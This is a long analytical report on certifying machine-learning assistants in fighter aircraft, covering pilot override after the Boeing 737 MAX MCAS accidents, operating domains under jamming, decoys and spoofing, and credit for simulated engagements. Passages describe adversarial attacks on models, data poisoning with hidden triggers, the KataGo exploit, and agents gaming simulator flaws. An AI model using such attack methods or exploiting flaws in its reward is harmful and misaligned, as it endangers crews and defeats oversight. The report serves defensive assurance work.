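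The Air Force introduced Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the system on the F-35A first prompts the pilot to act, takes over if the pilot does not respond, and then returns control. The US Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

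Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures as a minimum, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and counting a "save" means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. Even so, the record is much stronger than that of any learned assistant so far.

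### What went wrong with MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines generate extra lift, which makes the control column feel too light. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

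In the first design, MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that it also needed MCAS at low speed, where the load factor is normal, so it removed the load-factor condition and raised the low-speed limit to 2.5°. Removing that condition also removed an independent check, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could now start MCAS, although the aircraft has two.

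MCAS turned the stabiliser at about 0.27° per second. Under the original limit, the movement would have ended after about 2 seconds, whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit, it could last more than 9 seconds, so its effect depended on how quickly the pilot reacted. A pilot who responded after 4 seconds would face 1.1° of unwanted movement, and one who took 10 seconds the full 2.5°.

Pilots could stop MCAS's nose-down trim with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If a pilot corrected only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement, the aircraft would be 4° out of trim after four cycles. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS because it had to work while the pilot was pulling. To stop MCAS permanently, the crew had to use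 a pair of cut-out switches that disconnected the trim motor, then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. In their final report of October 2019, the Indonesian investigators noted that this grade spared the company the more rigorous failure analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board had already found that Boeing's simulator tests behind the grade moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a failed sensor. A false high reading from the sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the column, and produces airspeed and altitude warnings. The test pilots therefore faced a much simpler problem than the accident crews did.

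Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within 4 seconds. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most MAX pilots had never heard of it. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system being extended to operate at low speed. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the fleet, because Boeing had mistakenly linked it to an optional display.

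### The two accidents and the redesign

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had just installed a replacement sensor that read about 21° too high. The captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, another crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and completed the flight. They did not mention the switches or the stick shaker in the maintenance log.

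Boeing and the FAA then reminded airlines about the cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, after a sensor failed just after take-off. But the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. The electric trim came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The NTSB and the French investigation agency agreed that MCAS was central to the crash, but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, including the high thrust setting.

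Regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5°. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always counteract its stabiliser movements with the column alone. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and pilots must now practise in a simulator.

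### Which lessons apply to learned software

MCAS contained no trained model. It did what its specification required, and an engineer could have predicted the repeated activation by reading that specification. The fix added a few conditions. If function (d) turns towards a nonexistent missile because of a pattern in its training data, no engineer can find the faulty condition and rewrite it. Learning assurance would not have caught the MCAS problem, because it covers data and training rather than what the crew can do about a false activation.

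Almost all of the system-level mistakes can also occur with a learned assistant. It can depend on a single sensor, and its control authority can grow late in development. For example, developers could raise the load factor that (d) may command from 5 g to 7 g without retraining the model. The evidence for the trained function would look unchanged, even though a false turn would be far more dangerous. The certifying authority should therefore reopen the hazard assessment whenever the assistant's control authority changes.

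Disclosure is harder for a learned function. Boeing could have described MCAS in a paragraph, including the conditions that start it. The developers of (d) can tell pilots that it exists, what it may command and how to stop it, but they can't list every situation in which it will act. Pilots would have to experience false activations in a simulator, with all the accompanying warnings and distractions.

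### What a limit of override must specify

"The pilot can override" was true of MCAS, and 346 people died. The cases suggest that a usable specification has to settle five points.

- **Who can interrupt.** This may be the pilot, an instructor in a second seat or another automatic system. If several can, the specification needs an order of priority.
- **By what action.** The best choice is something pilots already do under stress. Boeing disabled such an action when it made the column ineffective against MCAS. But the action must not happen by accident, which is why the F-16 test aircraft required 19 pounds of force.
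- **Within what time.** The limit must include noticing, deciding, moving and the software's own delay, and pilots must meet it with the other alarms sounding.
- **With what authority left.** The pilot needs enough control to undo what the automation has already done. The second MAX crew disconnected the motor and then could not move the stabiliser.
- **What state follows.** The aircraft may be in a steep dive when the pilot gets it back, and the automation may start again. MCAS restarted after 5 seconds.

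Civil autopilot rules already cover part of this question. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes require a quick-disconnect control for each pilot and a distinct warning when the autopilot disengages. They also require that a pilot can apply force against the autopilot without creating a potential hazard. According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, Eric Geiselman and colleagues studied the Colgan crash and the loss of Air France Flight 447, and argued that the warning should come before the autopilot disconnects rather than after. Geiselman compared a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up his hands and leaving the aircraft to a colleague.

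Developers can test timing most directly. Sherry (2025) proposes measuring the probability of failure to complete, which is the share of interventions that finish too late, and treats less than 0.1% as acceptable. Comparing the average time an operator needs with the average time available is not enough, because both times vary with circumstances.

Suppose the times pilots take to veto a turn in (d) are normally distributed, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. In the engagement used earlier, the missile was 9 seconds away at detection and the veto window was 2 seconds, so about 98% of vetoes would come too late. Reducing this to 0.1% would require a window of about 4.5 seconds, so the assistant would need to detect the missile 11.5 seconds before it arrives. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 simulated engagements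 without a late veto.

### Applying the specification to (c) and (d)

One possible specification looks like this:

| | Function (c), after acceptance | Function (d), unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Who can interrupt | The pilot and the ground monitor | The same, and the monitor can also block the start |
| Action | Paddle switch or a firm push on the stick | The same action, both before and during the turn |
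| Time | At any moment, with a software delay below 0.2 seconds | A veto if the window allows it, otherwise a break-off at any moment |
| Authority left | Full normal control | Full normal control, with a load-factor limit on the assistant |
| State that follows | Pilot control, or automatic recovery if the fighter is low and diving | The same, and no new turn for the same track without fresh evidence |

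The values are proposed for this example, and an authority would want pilots to test them. The last row matters most near the ground. If the pilot interrupts in the 30° dive and needs 3 seconds to begin the pull-up, the fighter loses 900 feet in that time and another 370 in the pull-up. The handover therefore has to happen above 1,770 feet to keep the fighter above 500 feet. Below 1,770 feet, pressing the paddle switch should end the tactical manoeuvre and start a recovery, which a second press could stop.

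For (c), the pilot's acceptance must not count as permission for whatever comes next. To reverse the turn halfway through, the model should either get a new acceptance or stay within a limit the pilot approved at the start. Otherwise the aircraft could turn right when the pilot had accepted only a left turn.

Function (d) has a harder problem when the veto window is shorter than the pilot's reaction time. The pilot can then only break off a turn that has already begun, which may be worse than completing it or never starting it, because the fighter has lost speed and the missile is still coming. The veto should earn no certification credit in this case, just as advice that the pilot has no time to check should earn none. The evidence has to show instead that a false turn is tolerable, for example because the monitor keeps the fighter clear of the ground and the rest of the formation.

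The rule against a second turn for the same track is a lesson from MCAS. It prevents a series of unwanted turns if the first alarm was false, but a pilot who breaks off the turn by mistake while a real missile approaches loses the assistant's help. "Fresh evidence" could mean confirmation from a sensor not involved in the first alarm.

An unconscious pilot can't accept anything, so (c) never starts. If the pilot loses consciousness after accepting, (c) should finish or end in level flight rather than return control to the pilot. Function (d) treats silence as consent, so it acts even when the pilot is unconscious. This could save the pilot's life, but it also removes the last human check. A hard turn could also keep the pilot unconscious for longer, since high g drains blood from the brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*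 (2025) points out that *do no harm* in a ground-collision system includes not injuring the pilot. For (d), this suggests a lower load-factor limit whenever the pilot has stopped responding, even if that makes the turn less effective against the missile.

A real counterpart to (d) has flown on the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues tested their filter. On 23 February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a learned agent had performed missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* (2026). The X-62A flies with a safety pilot who watches the agent and can disconnect it. A pilot alone in a fight has other work to do, so the test provides little evidence about whether a combat pilot could interrupt the agent in time.

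### EASA's expectations and the pilots' objection

Issue 02 of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the management of shared operational authority among its main challenges. Its definitions let the user intervene in every action of a Level 2 system. At Level 2B, EASA also expects the system to process and act on a user's rejection of its proposal. These requirements do not specify a maximum time or a control force for the intervention, or the state the aircraft should be in afterwards. An applicant for (c) or (d) would have to propose these, and an MCRI would be a sensible place to agree them.

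The European Cockpit Association (ECA) wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, its joint paper with the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), would let AI present options but "never a fixed outcome". The pilot would choose which option to take, if any, and start every action. The pilot could also override any automation that uses an AI system's output.

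Under that position, (d) is unacceptable, and (c) is acceptable only if the pilot has a real choice. Even (b) would have to show more than one turn. The two associations also argue that if the machine makes part of the decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and pilots may start choosing what protects them from blame over what is safest. A fighter pilot who expects an inquiry after every rejected recommendation could easily develop the same habit.

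Pilots have the strongest case for overriding the automation when a decision needs context that the software lacks. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as an independent decision-maker whose judgement keeps the system safe in unpredictable conditions. The Lufthansa crew over Spain used that judgement when they worked out that the protection was at fault.

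But some protections work only if they act without waiting for the pilot. If Auto GCAS waited for the pilot to start the recovery, it would be a seventh warning system and could not help an unconscious pilot. The associations' rule for AI does not forbid Auto GCAS, because it is conventional software, but the reason for letting it act first would be the same if it used AI.

That argument applies only partly to (d). Auto GCAS responds at the last moment to mapped terrain, with a manoeuvre that is nearly always harmless if unnecessary. Function (d) may be reacting to a missile that doesn't exist, and its turn can make the fighter lose altitude, speed and its place in the formation. The pilots' rule is a good default for learned tactical decisions. An authority could reasonably make an exception where the threat leaves the pilot too little time to react and the applicant has shown that an unnecessary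 turn is survivable, provided the pilot can still break off the turn.

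## Can an operating domain be defined when an adversary deceives the sensors?

Developers can define an operating domain for a combat assistant, but only in terms of what its sensors report. If an enemy makes a decoy look like an aircraft, the reports stay inside the domain although the real situation is outside it. The domain is still useful because it records what the developers tested and lets software detect the simpler departures, but it can't support as much of the safety argument as it does in civil aviation.

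### Two domains, and why EASA relies on them

EASA defines separate domains for the whole system and its learned component. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work as intended, such as altitudes, weather and airspace. The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions for the learned component in more detail, listing operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and the dependencies between them. Some of these parameters, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image, would mean little to a pilot.

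The ODD is often narrower than the OD. A fighter may fly in any weather while the network that processes its camera images works only in clear air. In rare cases, part of the ODD is wider because training on a broader range of data improves the model.

Nobody can trace a network's weights to written requirements, but the operating domain partly makes up for this. It determines which data the developers collect, which conditions they test and what the aircraft monitors in flight. The bounds on the network's error rate also hold only if the domain's distributions match those in operation. EASA's 2026 conference paper still describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

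### A domain for function (b)

EASA doesn't prescribe a format for either domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, adapts a table from an ISO standard for automated driving. It applies the table to PYCASX, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise pilots how to avoid colliding with another aircraft.

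The developers start with the OD, sorting its conditions into fixed surroundings, environment and moving elements, and stating which values of each condition the domain includes or excludes. To get the ODD, they keep the conditions that matter to the network and convert them into quantities it can perceive. In PYCASX, for instance, they replace the altitudes of two aircraft with the difference between them. They then add to the table a group of operating parameters for the effects of other equipment, and two columns for the distribution and source of each value. They treat any condition missing from the table as irrelevant, an assumption they have to validate later.

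A short ODD for function (b), which recommends a manoeuvre, might look like this. The values are invented.

| Group | Qualifier | Attribute | Value | Distribution in the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving elements, own aircraft | Include | Altitude above ground | 500–45,000 feet | Mostly 10,000–30,000 | Air data and terrain map |
| Moving elements, own aircraft | Include | Speed | 200–700 knots | Mostly 350–500 | Air data |
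| Moving elements, others | Include | Number of tracks | 1–50 | Mostly below 12 | Mission computer |
| Environment | Include | Jamming | Up to 100 times receiver noise | None in 80% of engagements | Radar receiver |
| Environment | Exclude | Jamming that hides a target's distance | Any | Not applicable | Radar |
| Operating parameters | Include | Radar state | Working, with an update at least every 0.5 seconds | Constant | Radar self-test |
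| Operating parameters | Include | GPS error | Up to 20 metres | As measured on test flights | GPS compared with inertial navigation |

Pilots and engineers can both read such a table, and conventional software can check most of its rows in flight. But the table covers every combination of the values it includes. It therefore covers 50 tracks at 500 feet under the strongest permitted jamming, even if the developers have no recording of similar conditions. It also covers 200 knots at 45,000 feet, a combination at which the fighter probably couldn't stay in level flight. EASA wants the ODD to reflect such dependencies, but Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can't express conditions involving several parameters or changes over time.

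The distribution column is the hardest to fill in. For PYCASX, the researchers completed it only for constants, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have not yet collected. Partly for this reason, they count only 8 of the 11 requirements they took from EASA as completely fulfilled and the other 3 as partially fulfilled.

### An opponent chooses the conditions

An enemy, unlike the weather, can search for the conditions in which a network fails. Suppose (b) gives bad advice in only one small part of its domain, which accounts for 1 in 100,000 practice engagements. Its measured error rate will be about 1 in 100,000. If an enemy discovers that part and can steer 1 engagement in 10 into it, the error rate rises to 10%. Neither the measured rate nor the rule of three, though valid for practice flights, puts an upper limit on the error rate in a war.

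Developers can't rely on collecting data from the real distribution either, because air forces keep some radar and jamming signals, called wartime reserve modes, off the air in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The distribution column for jamming would then be based on exercises and intelligence estimates. EASA expects applicants to record data in service and check it for shifts in distribution, but here the shift could come when a war starts.

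PYCASX is defined for a civil domain in which both aircraft must carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's own position. An enemy has every reason to switch it off or broadcast a false position. The researchers also set the GPS error to zero, reasoning that at high altitude only uncommon causes such as solar storms produce large errors. That may be acceptable for demonstrating a method, but a fighter's developers would have to replace both assumptions.

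Even with a complete set of peacetime data, a system can meet situations that only look normal. EASA calls a data point an outlier if it lies outside the range of at least one parameter, and a novelty if it lies inside all the ranges but would fall outside the range of a parameter the developers left out. EASA says novelties generally result from an incomplete description of the domain, which developers can extend after analysing the novelties. An enemy can also create novelties on purpose. A good decoy, for example, has a plausible speed, altitude and radar echo, and the missing parameter is whether it is really an aircraft.

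### Jamming, decoys and false navigation signals

**Jamming** fits a domain table fairly well, because a radar receiver can measure how much unwanted power it receives. If the target itself carries the jammer, the radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance R, while the jamming weakens only with its square:

jamming / echo ∝ P · R² / (1/1) for a jammer of power P

, with the radar's power and the target's size both set to 1

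The radar can pick out the target once the ratio of jamming to target echo falls below some limit, so a jammer with four times the power halves the distance at which that happens, for instance from 40 kilometres to 20. The enemy chooses the jammer's power. A limit on power also doesn't account for the form of the signal, so two equally powerful jammers can affect a radar differently, and the developers may have tested only one of them.

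**Decoys** can push an assistant outside its domain or mislead it while it stays inside. If 12 enemy aircraft release 40 small drones that imitate them, the radar shows 52 tracks and (b) is outside its domain. With 30 drones, the radar shows 42 tracks and the situation meets every condition in the table, although most of the tracks are false. The smaller number is more dangerous in one respect, because the assistant keeps giving advice.

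**Navigation spoofing** means transmitting false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. A sudden jump is easy to notice, so a careful attacker shifts the position slowly. Suppose the fighter checks GPS against its inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's own motion and may drift by half a metre per second. A false signal that shifts the position no faster than this looks like ordinary drift, and after 10 minutes the error can reach 300 metres. The fighter's own radar still measures enemy positions correctly relative to the aircraft, but tracks received from other aircraft as map positions are up to 300 metres off, and the terrain map gives the ground height at the wrong place. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two civil regulators agreed to improve how they share information about interference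 with satellite navigation.

### Adversarial inputs and poisoned data

Jamming, decoys and spoofing deceive the sensors, but an adversary can also make the model fail when the sensor data is accurate. EASA calls this an evasion attack and compares it to an optical illusion. Its example is an image projected onto a runway that makes a landing assistant report an obstacle. In combat, an enemy pilot might turn the assistant's good recommendation into a bad one by changing heading by 3° at the right moment.

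The enemy first has to find such a change. EASA describes "oracle" attacks, in which someone feeds a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. An enemy who recovered the assistant from a crashed fighter could do this for months. An attack that worked on that copy would work on the whole fleet until the air force replaced the model.

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack on KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players. They trained a second program only to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games, although it was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then fail to detect that the ring was in danger of capture.

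In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these protected KataGo against the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with variations on the ring. These results are now dated and provide little evidence of how the latest programs would do. The attackers could also practise against an exact copy of KataGo, whereas an enemy air force would not normally have a copy of the system it wanted to deceive. Still, Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so building a defence should have been easier in Go than in air combat.

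Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data or the model to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. EASA gives the example of labelling many images of helicopters as aeroplanes. It suggests checking a model before it enters service with a technique called STRIP, which mixes an input with unrelated inputs. If the output hardly changes, the input may contain a hidden trigger that controls the model. STRIP comes from image recognition, so the developers of (b) would have to adapt it to tracks.

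An enemy could also influence the training data without breaking into a computer. If its pilots always turned left when intercepted in peacetime, a network trained on recordings of those intercepts might expect a left turn in war. EASA's requirements on the origin and integrity of data would not expose this, because the recordings would be authentic.

### How much is an alarm worth?

EASA expects a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of deceptive inputs and for 1% of honest ones. If b is the share of inputs that are deceptive, the share of alarms that are true is

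0.95b / [0.95b + 0.01(1 − b)]

The table gives the results for 100,000 inputs.

| Deceptive inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Missed deceptions | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 5 | About 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 50 | About 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 500 | About 91% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A pilot who trains in the first row's conditions learns that about ten in eleven alarms are false, and may keep ignoring alarms in a war where nine in ten are true. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring in the last row, where about 1 in 180 inputs that raise no alarm is deceptive, compared with about 1 in 20,000 in the first.

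A false-alarm rate of 1% also means little until the developers define what counts as an input. If each check counts, a detector that checks the tracks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour and would raise 720 false alarms. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these, but it would also delay real alarms, and whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next.

The 95% detection rate is the weaker of the two figures because it comes from deceptions the developers knew about. An enemy with a copy of the detector would look for deceptions it misses. If 1 input in 10 were deceptive and detection fell to 20%, about 69% of alarms would still be correct, so pilots might not notice the change. But the detector would miss 8,000 of the 10,000 deceptions in every 100,000 inputs, instead of 500.

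### Stating the domain by sensor consistency

The developers can require the sensors to agree instead of trying to list every kind of deception. One rule might be that the radar's and an infrared sensor's bearings to a target must differ by no more than 1°. The German table can't directly express a relation between two parameters, but conventional software can calculate the difference between the bearings, and the table can treat that difference as a single parameter with a range of 0° to 1°.

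The tolerance has to allow for ordinary measurement error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3° for the radar and 0.1° for the infrared sensor, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.32°, and roughly 1 comparison in 600 will exceed 1° without any deception. But at 20 kilometres, 1° corresponds to about 350 metres. If an aircraft tows a decoy on a 100-metre cable, the radar could follow the decoy while the infrared sensor follows the aircraft, without breaking the rule. Cloud can also block the infrared sensor, so the developers must decide whether (b) may then rely on radar alone.

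This is still the most useful way to define the domain, because it catches some deceptions nobody has seen before. It works best with sensors that are hard to deceive together. Radio jamming doesn't affect an infrared sensor, and inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Suppose a decoy fools the radar in 30% of attempts and the infrared sensor in 20%. If the two failures were independent, the decoy would fool both sensors in 6% of attempts. But an enemy who knows about the infrared sensor will build decoys that also give off heat, and the rate of fooling both could then approach 20%.

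### Red teams and a lower level of assistance

A red team is a group that tries to defeat a system as an enemy would. Its work would extend the robustness tests that EASA already expects. For (b), the team should search over manoeuvres and signals an enemy could produce. Altering the network's inputs one at a time would create impossible tracks, such as a target whose distance shrinks while its closing speed is zero.

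A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but failed attacks are harder to interpret because 3,000 of them are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. The report to the authority should therefore state how long the team searched, what access it had to the model and which methods it used. After any retraining, the team should attack again with new methods, since the Go defences often stopped only the old attacks.

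When the aircraft detects that it has left the domain, it can withdraw the riskier functions. Functions (c) and (d) would no longer start manoeuvres, and (b) would no longer give advice. EASA's concept paper supports this approach, since it calls for systems that fail "safely and securely" under novel attacks. Falling back to function (a), the threat display, isn't automatically safe, because the display uses the same tracks. It should show which sensor each track comes from and stop ranking the threats if the ranking is also outside its domain. The ground monitor and its backup control should stay on if their own sensors are healthy.

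Fallback also gives the enemy a way to switch the assistant off. In the earlier example, forty drones would be enough, and the enemy could release them when the pilot was busiest. The applicant would have to show that the pilot can cope with losing the assistant at that moment, and pilots would need to practise doing so.

### What security standards cover

EASA also applies AMC 20-42, its guidance on airworthiness security for civil aircraft, to machine-learning systems. The applicant identifies threats that could affect safety, reduces the risks to an acceptable level and verifies that the protection works. ED-202B and its American counterpart DO-326B set out such a process for aircraft development. The process would help protect the training data, the computers that build the model and the equipment that loads it into the fighter. It could also make the model harder to copy from a recovered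 aircraft.

These standards address intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The previous edition, ED-202A/DO-326A, included malware and forged data in that definition but excluded electromagnetic jamming. A false satellite signal is arguably forged data, but a drone that resembles an aircraft is hard to fit into the definition. A manufacturer could therefore follow the whole security process and still fail to address much of the deception problem. A military authority would need to ask for a separate electronic warfare assessment based on secret intelligence about the enemy's equipment.

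That assessment would also need an expiry date. EASA says that no commonly recognised protection for learned systems has proved effective in all cases, and that their initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. An enemy who captures a fighter or reveals a new jamming signal could make the assessment out of date immediately.

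## How much can simulation count towards certification?

Simulated engagements can count towards certification where developers have checked the simulator against real flights, for instance by comparing how much height an aircraft loses in a turn. They can't show how an assistant behaves in conditions the simulator leaves out, and an enemy's deceptions are among the hardest conditions to simulate. Combat agents, the learned models that fly or direct a fighter, still have to do most of their training in simulation. Flights in the United States and Sweden have shown that such agents can control a real fighter, but none of those flights was a certification.

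### How an agent learns in a simulator

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the agent reads the state of the fight and moves the controls. The simulator then calculates the next state and gives the agent a reward, which may be negative. The training program adjusts the agent's parameters to increase the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

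*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a simulated F-16. Three networks could each fly the aircraft, moving the controls 50 times a second. One was for getting behind the opponent, and the other two were mainly for getting into a firing position. A fourth network chose among them 10 times a second.

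The simulator itself rewarded only hits, which a beginner almost never scores. The team therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as pointing the nose at the opponent, and a penalty for flying low. At height h in feet, the penalty was

4 / (1 + e^((h − 1300)/20))

The penalty for flying low was 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. But the discount factor, γ, was 0.99, so a penalty ten seconds away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. The agent therefore learned mainly from rewards and penalties in the next few seconds, and the low-flying penalty does not prove that it will always pull out of a dive in time.

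One training run used tens of thousands of engagements, each lasting up to five minutes. Flying 50,000 full-length engagements with real aircraft would take more than 4,000 hours, and an agent that has just started training would crash in many of them because it moves the controls almost at random.

### How an agent exploits a simulator's errors

Training favours whatever earns a high reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena, and some of them used a flaw in its collision physics to push ramps out of the arena, where their opponents couldn't use them. If a flight simulator underestimated drag in very tight turns, an agent could learn to turn that way constantly, which would make a real fighter run out of speed. Human pilots might hardly notice the same flaw, because they wouldn't practise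 thousands of variations to find the most rewarding one.

A simulation's rules can also lead an agent to learn tactics that would be dangerous in a real aircraft. In the competition that Pope and colleagues entered, an aircraft scored hits whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within 1° of its nose. An engagement ended when one aircraft had taken too much damage or gone below 1,000 feet, or when time ran out. Their description lists no penalty for a collision. Their agent learned to make head-on gun attacks, which worked well in the simulation. US fighter pilots do not practise these attacks against each other because they might collide.

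Another problem is how a system behaves after the point where its simulation ended. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports flights of a learned interceptor against a virtual target, an empty point in the sky. Each training engagement had ended when the interceptor reached the target, but in the real flights it flew straight through, and in three of six engagements it then manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again. The developers of function (d), which starts an evasive turn by itself, would have to make sure their simulation continues after the missile has passed.

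### What a simulated result needs to earn credit

Certification credit means that an authority accepts a simulation's results as evidence of compliance, often in place of some flight tests. The authority needs to know what the simulator is for, how well it matches real flights, how large the remaining errors are and exactly which version produced the results.

The US Department of Defense approves a simulator for a specific purpose and calls this approval "accreditation". A simulator accredited for pilot training would therefore need a new assessment before its results could support a claim about function (c), which flies a manoeuvre after the pilot accepts it. The claim might be that the fighter never goes below 500 feet in a descending turn.

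For that claim, the developers must compare simulated and real height loss at the relevant speeds, dive angles and weights. A good match in turn rate at 20,000 feet would not be enough. They should also make the comparison with flights they did not use to tune the simulator, for the same reason they keep test data separate from training data.

Suppose testers fly 20 turns, and the worst loses 60 feet more than the simulator predicted. If the minimum safe altitude is 500 feet, they could then count every simulated engagement that goes below 560 feet as unsafe. This margin is only partly justified, because 20 turns show with 95% confidence that no more than 14% of turns would exceed the largest error found (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A claim about rarer errors would need more flights or a physical argument for why the error can't grow.

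Configuration control means recording and fixing the versions of the agent, the flight model, the simulated opponents and the computer. The computer matters because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, as described earlier. Pope and colleagues found differences of about a millionth, which sometimes turned a win into a loss over thousands of control decisions. They retrained the networks with fewer decimal places to make the results agree.

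According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 applies learning assurance to whether training "scenarios", as well as data, are correct, complete and representative. When an agent learns by flying simulated engagements, the simulator generates everything the agent experiences, so the assurance case would include the simulator from the start of training.

### AlphaDogfight, 2020

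The AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether machine-learning agents could master close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and the practice opponents for eight teams. In the final in August 2020, an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's 16 kills to 4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew with a virtual-reality headset, 5 to 0.

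The trials showed that an agent could outfly a skilled pilot under the simulator's rules, but five wins are a small sample. An agent that lost 45% of such fights would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had "perfect state information". At 2,000 feet, the 1° firing zone extends only 35 feet either side of the centre line, so a 50-foot error in the opponent's estimated position could make a perfectly aimed shot miss.

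The Lockheed Martin agent's test results are more useful for airworthiness than its score against the pilot. Pope and colleagues tested their final version in 300 engagements, and it never lost by flying below the 1,000-foot floor. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such losses is probably no more than about 1%. A version whose fourth network had trained for one day less lost that way three times in 300. In a later pair of versions, these losses rose with training, from none after three days to three after four. Chance could explain both differences, but an authority would still want results for the exact version that will fly.

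AlphaDogfight could not have led to a certification, because it involved no aircraft or real sensors and tested no claim about a real F-16.

### The X-62A, 2022–2024

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme moved agents from the simulator to the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew different agents on it in December 2022. The opponents and weapons were simulated. The team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA had skipped a planned stage with small drones, and said this saved a year or more.

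The programme flew 21 times between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a live aircraft, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) adds in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have collided in about 1.1 seconds.

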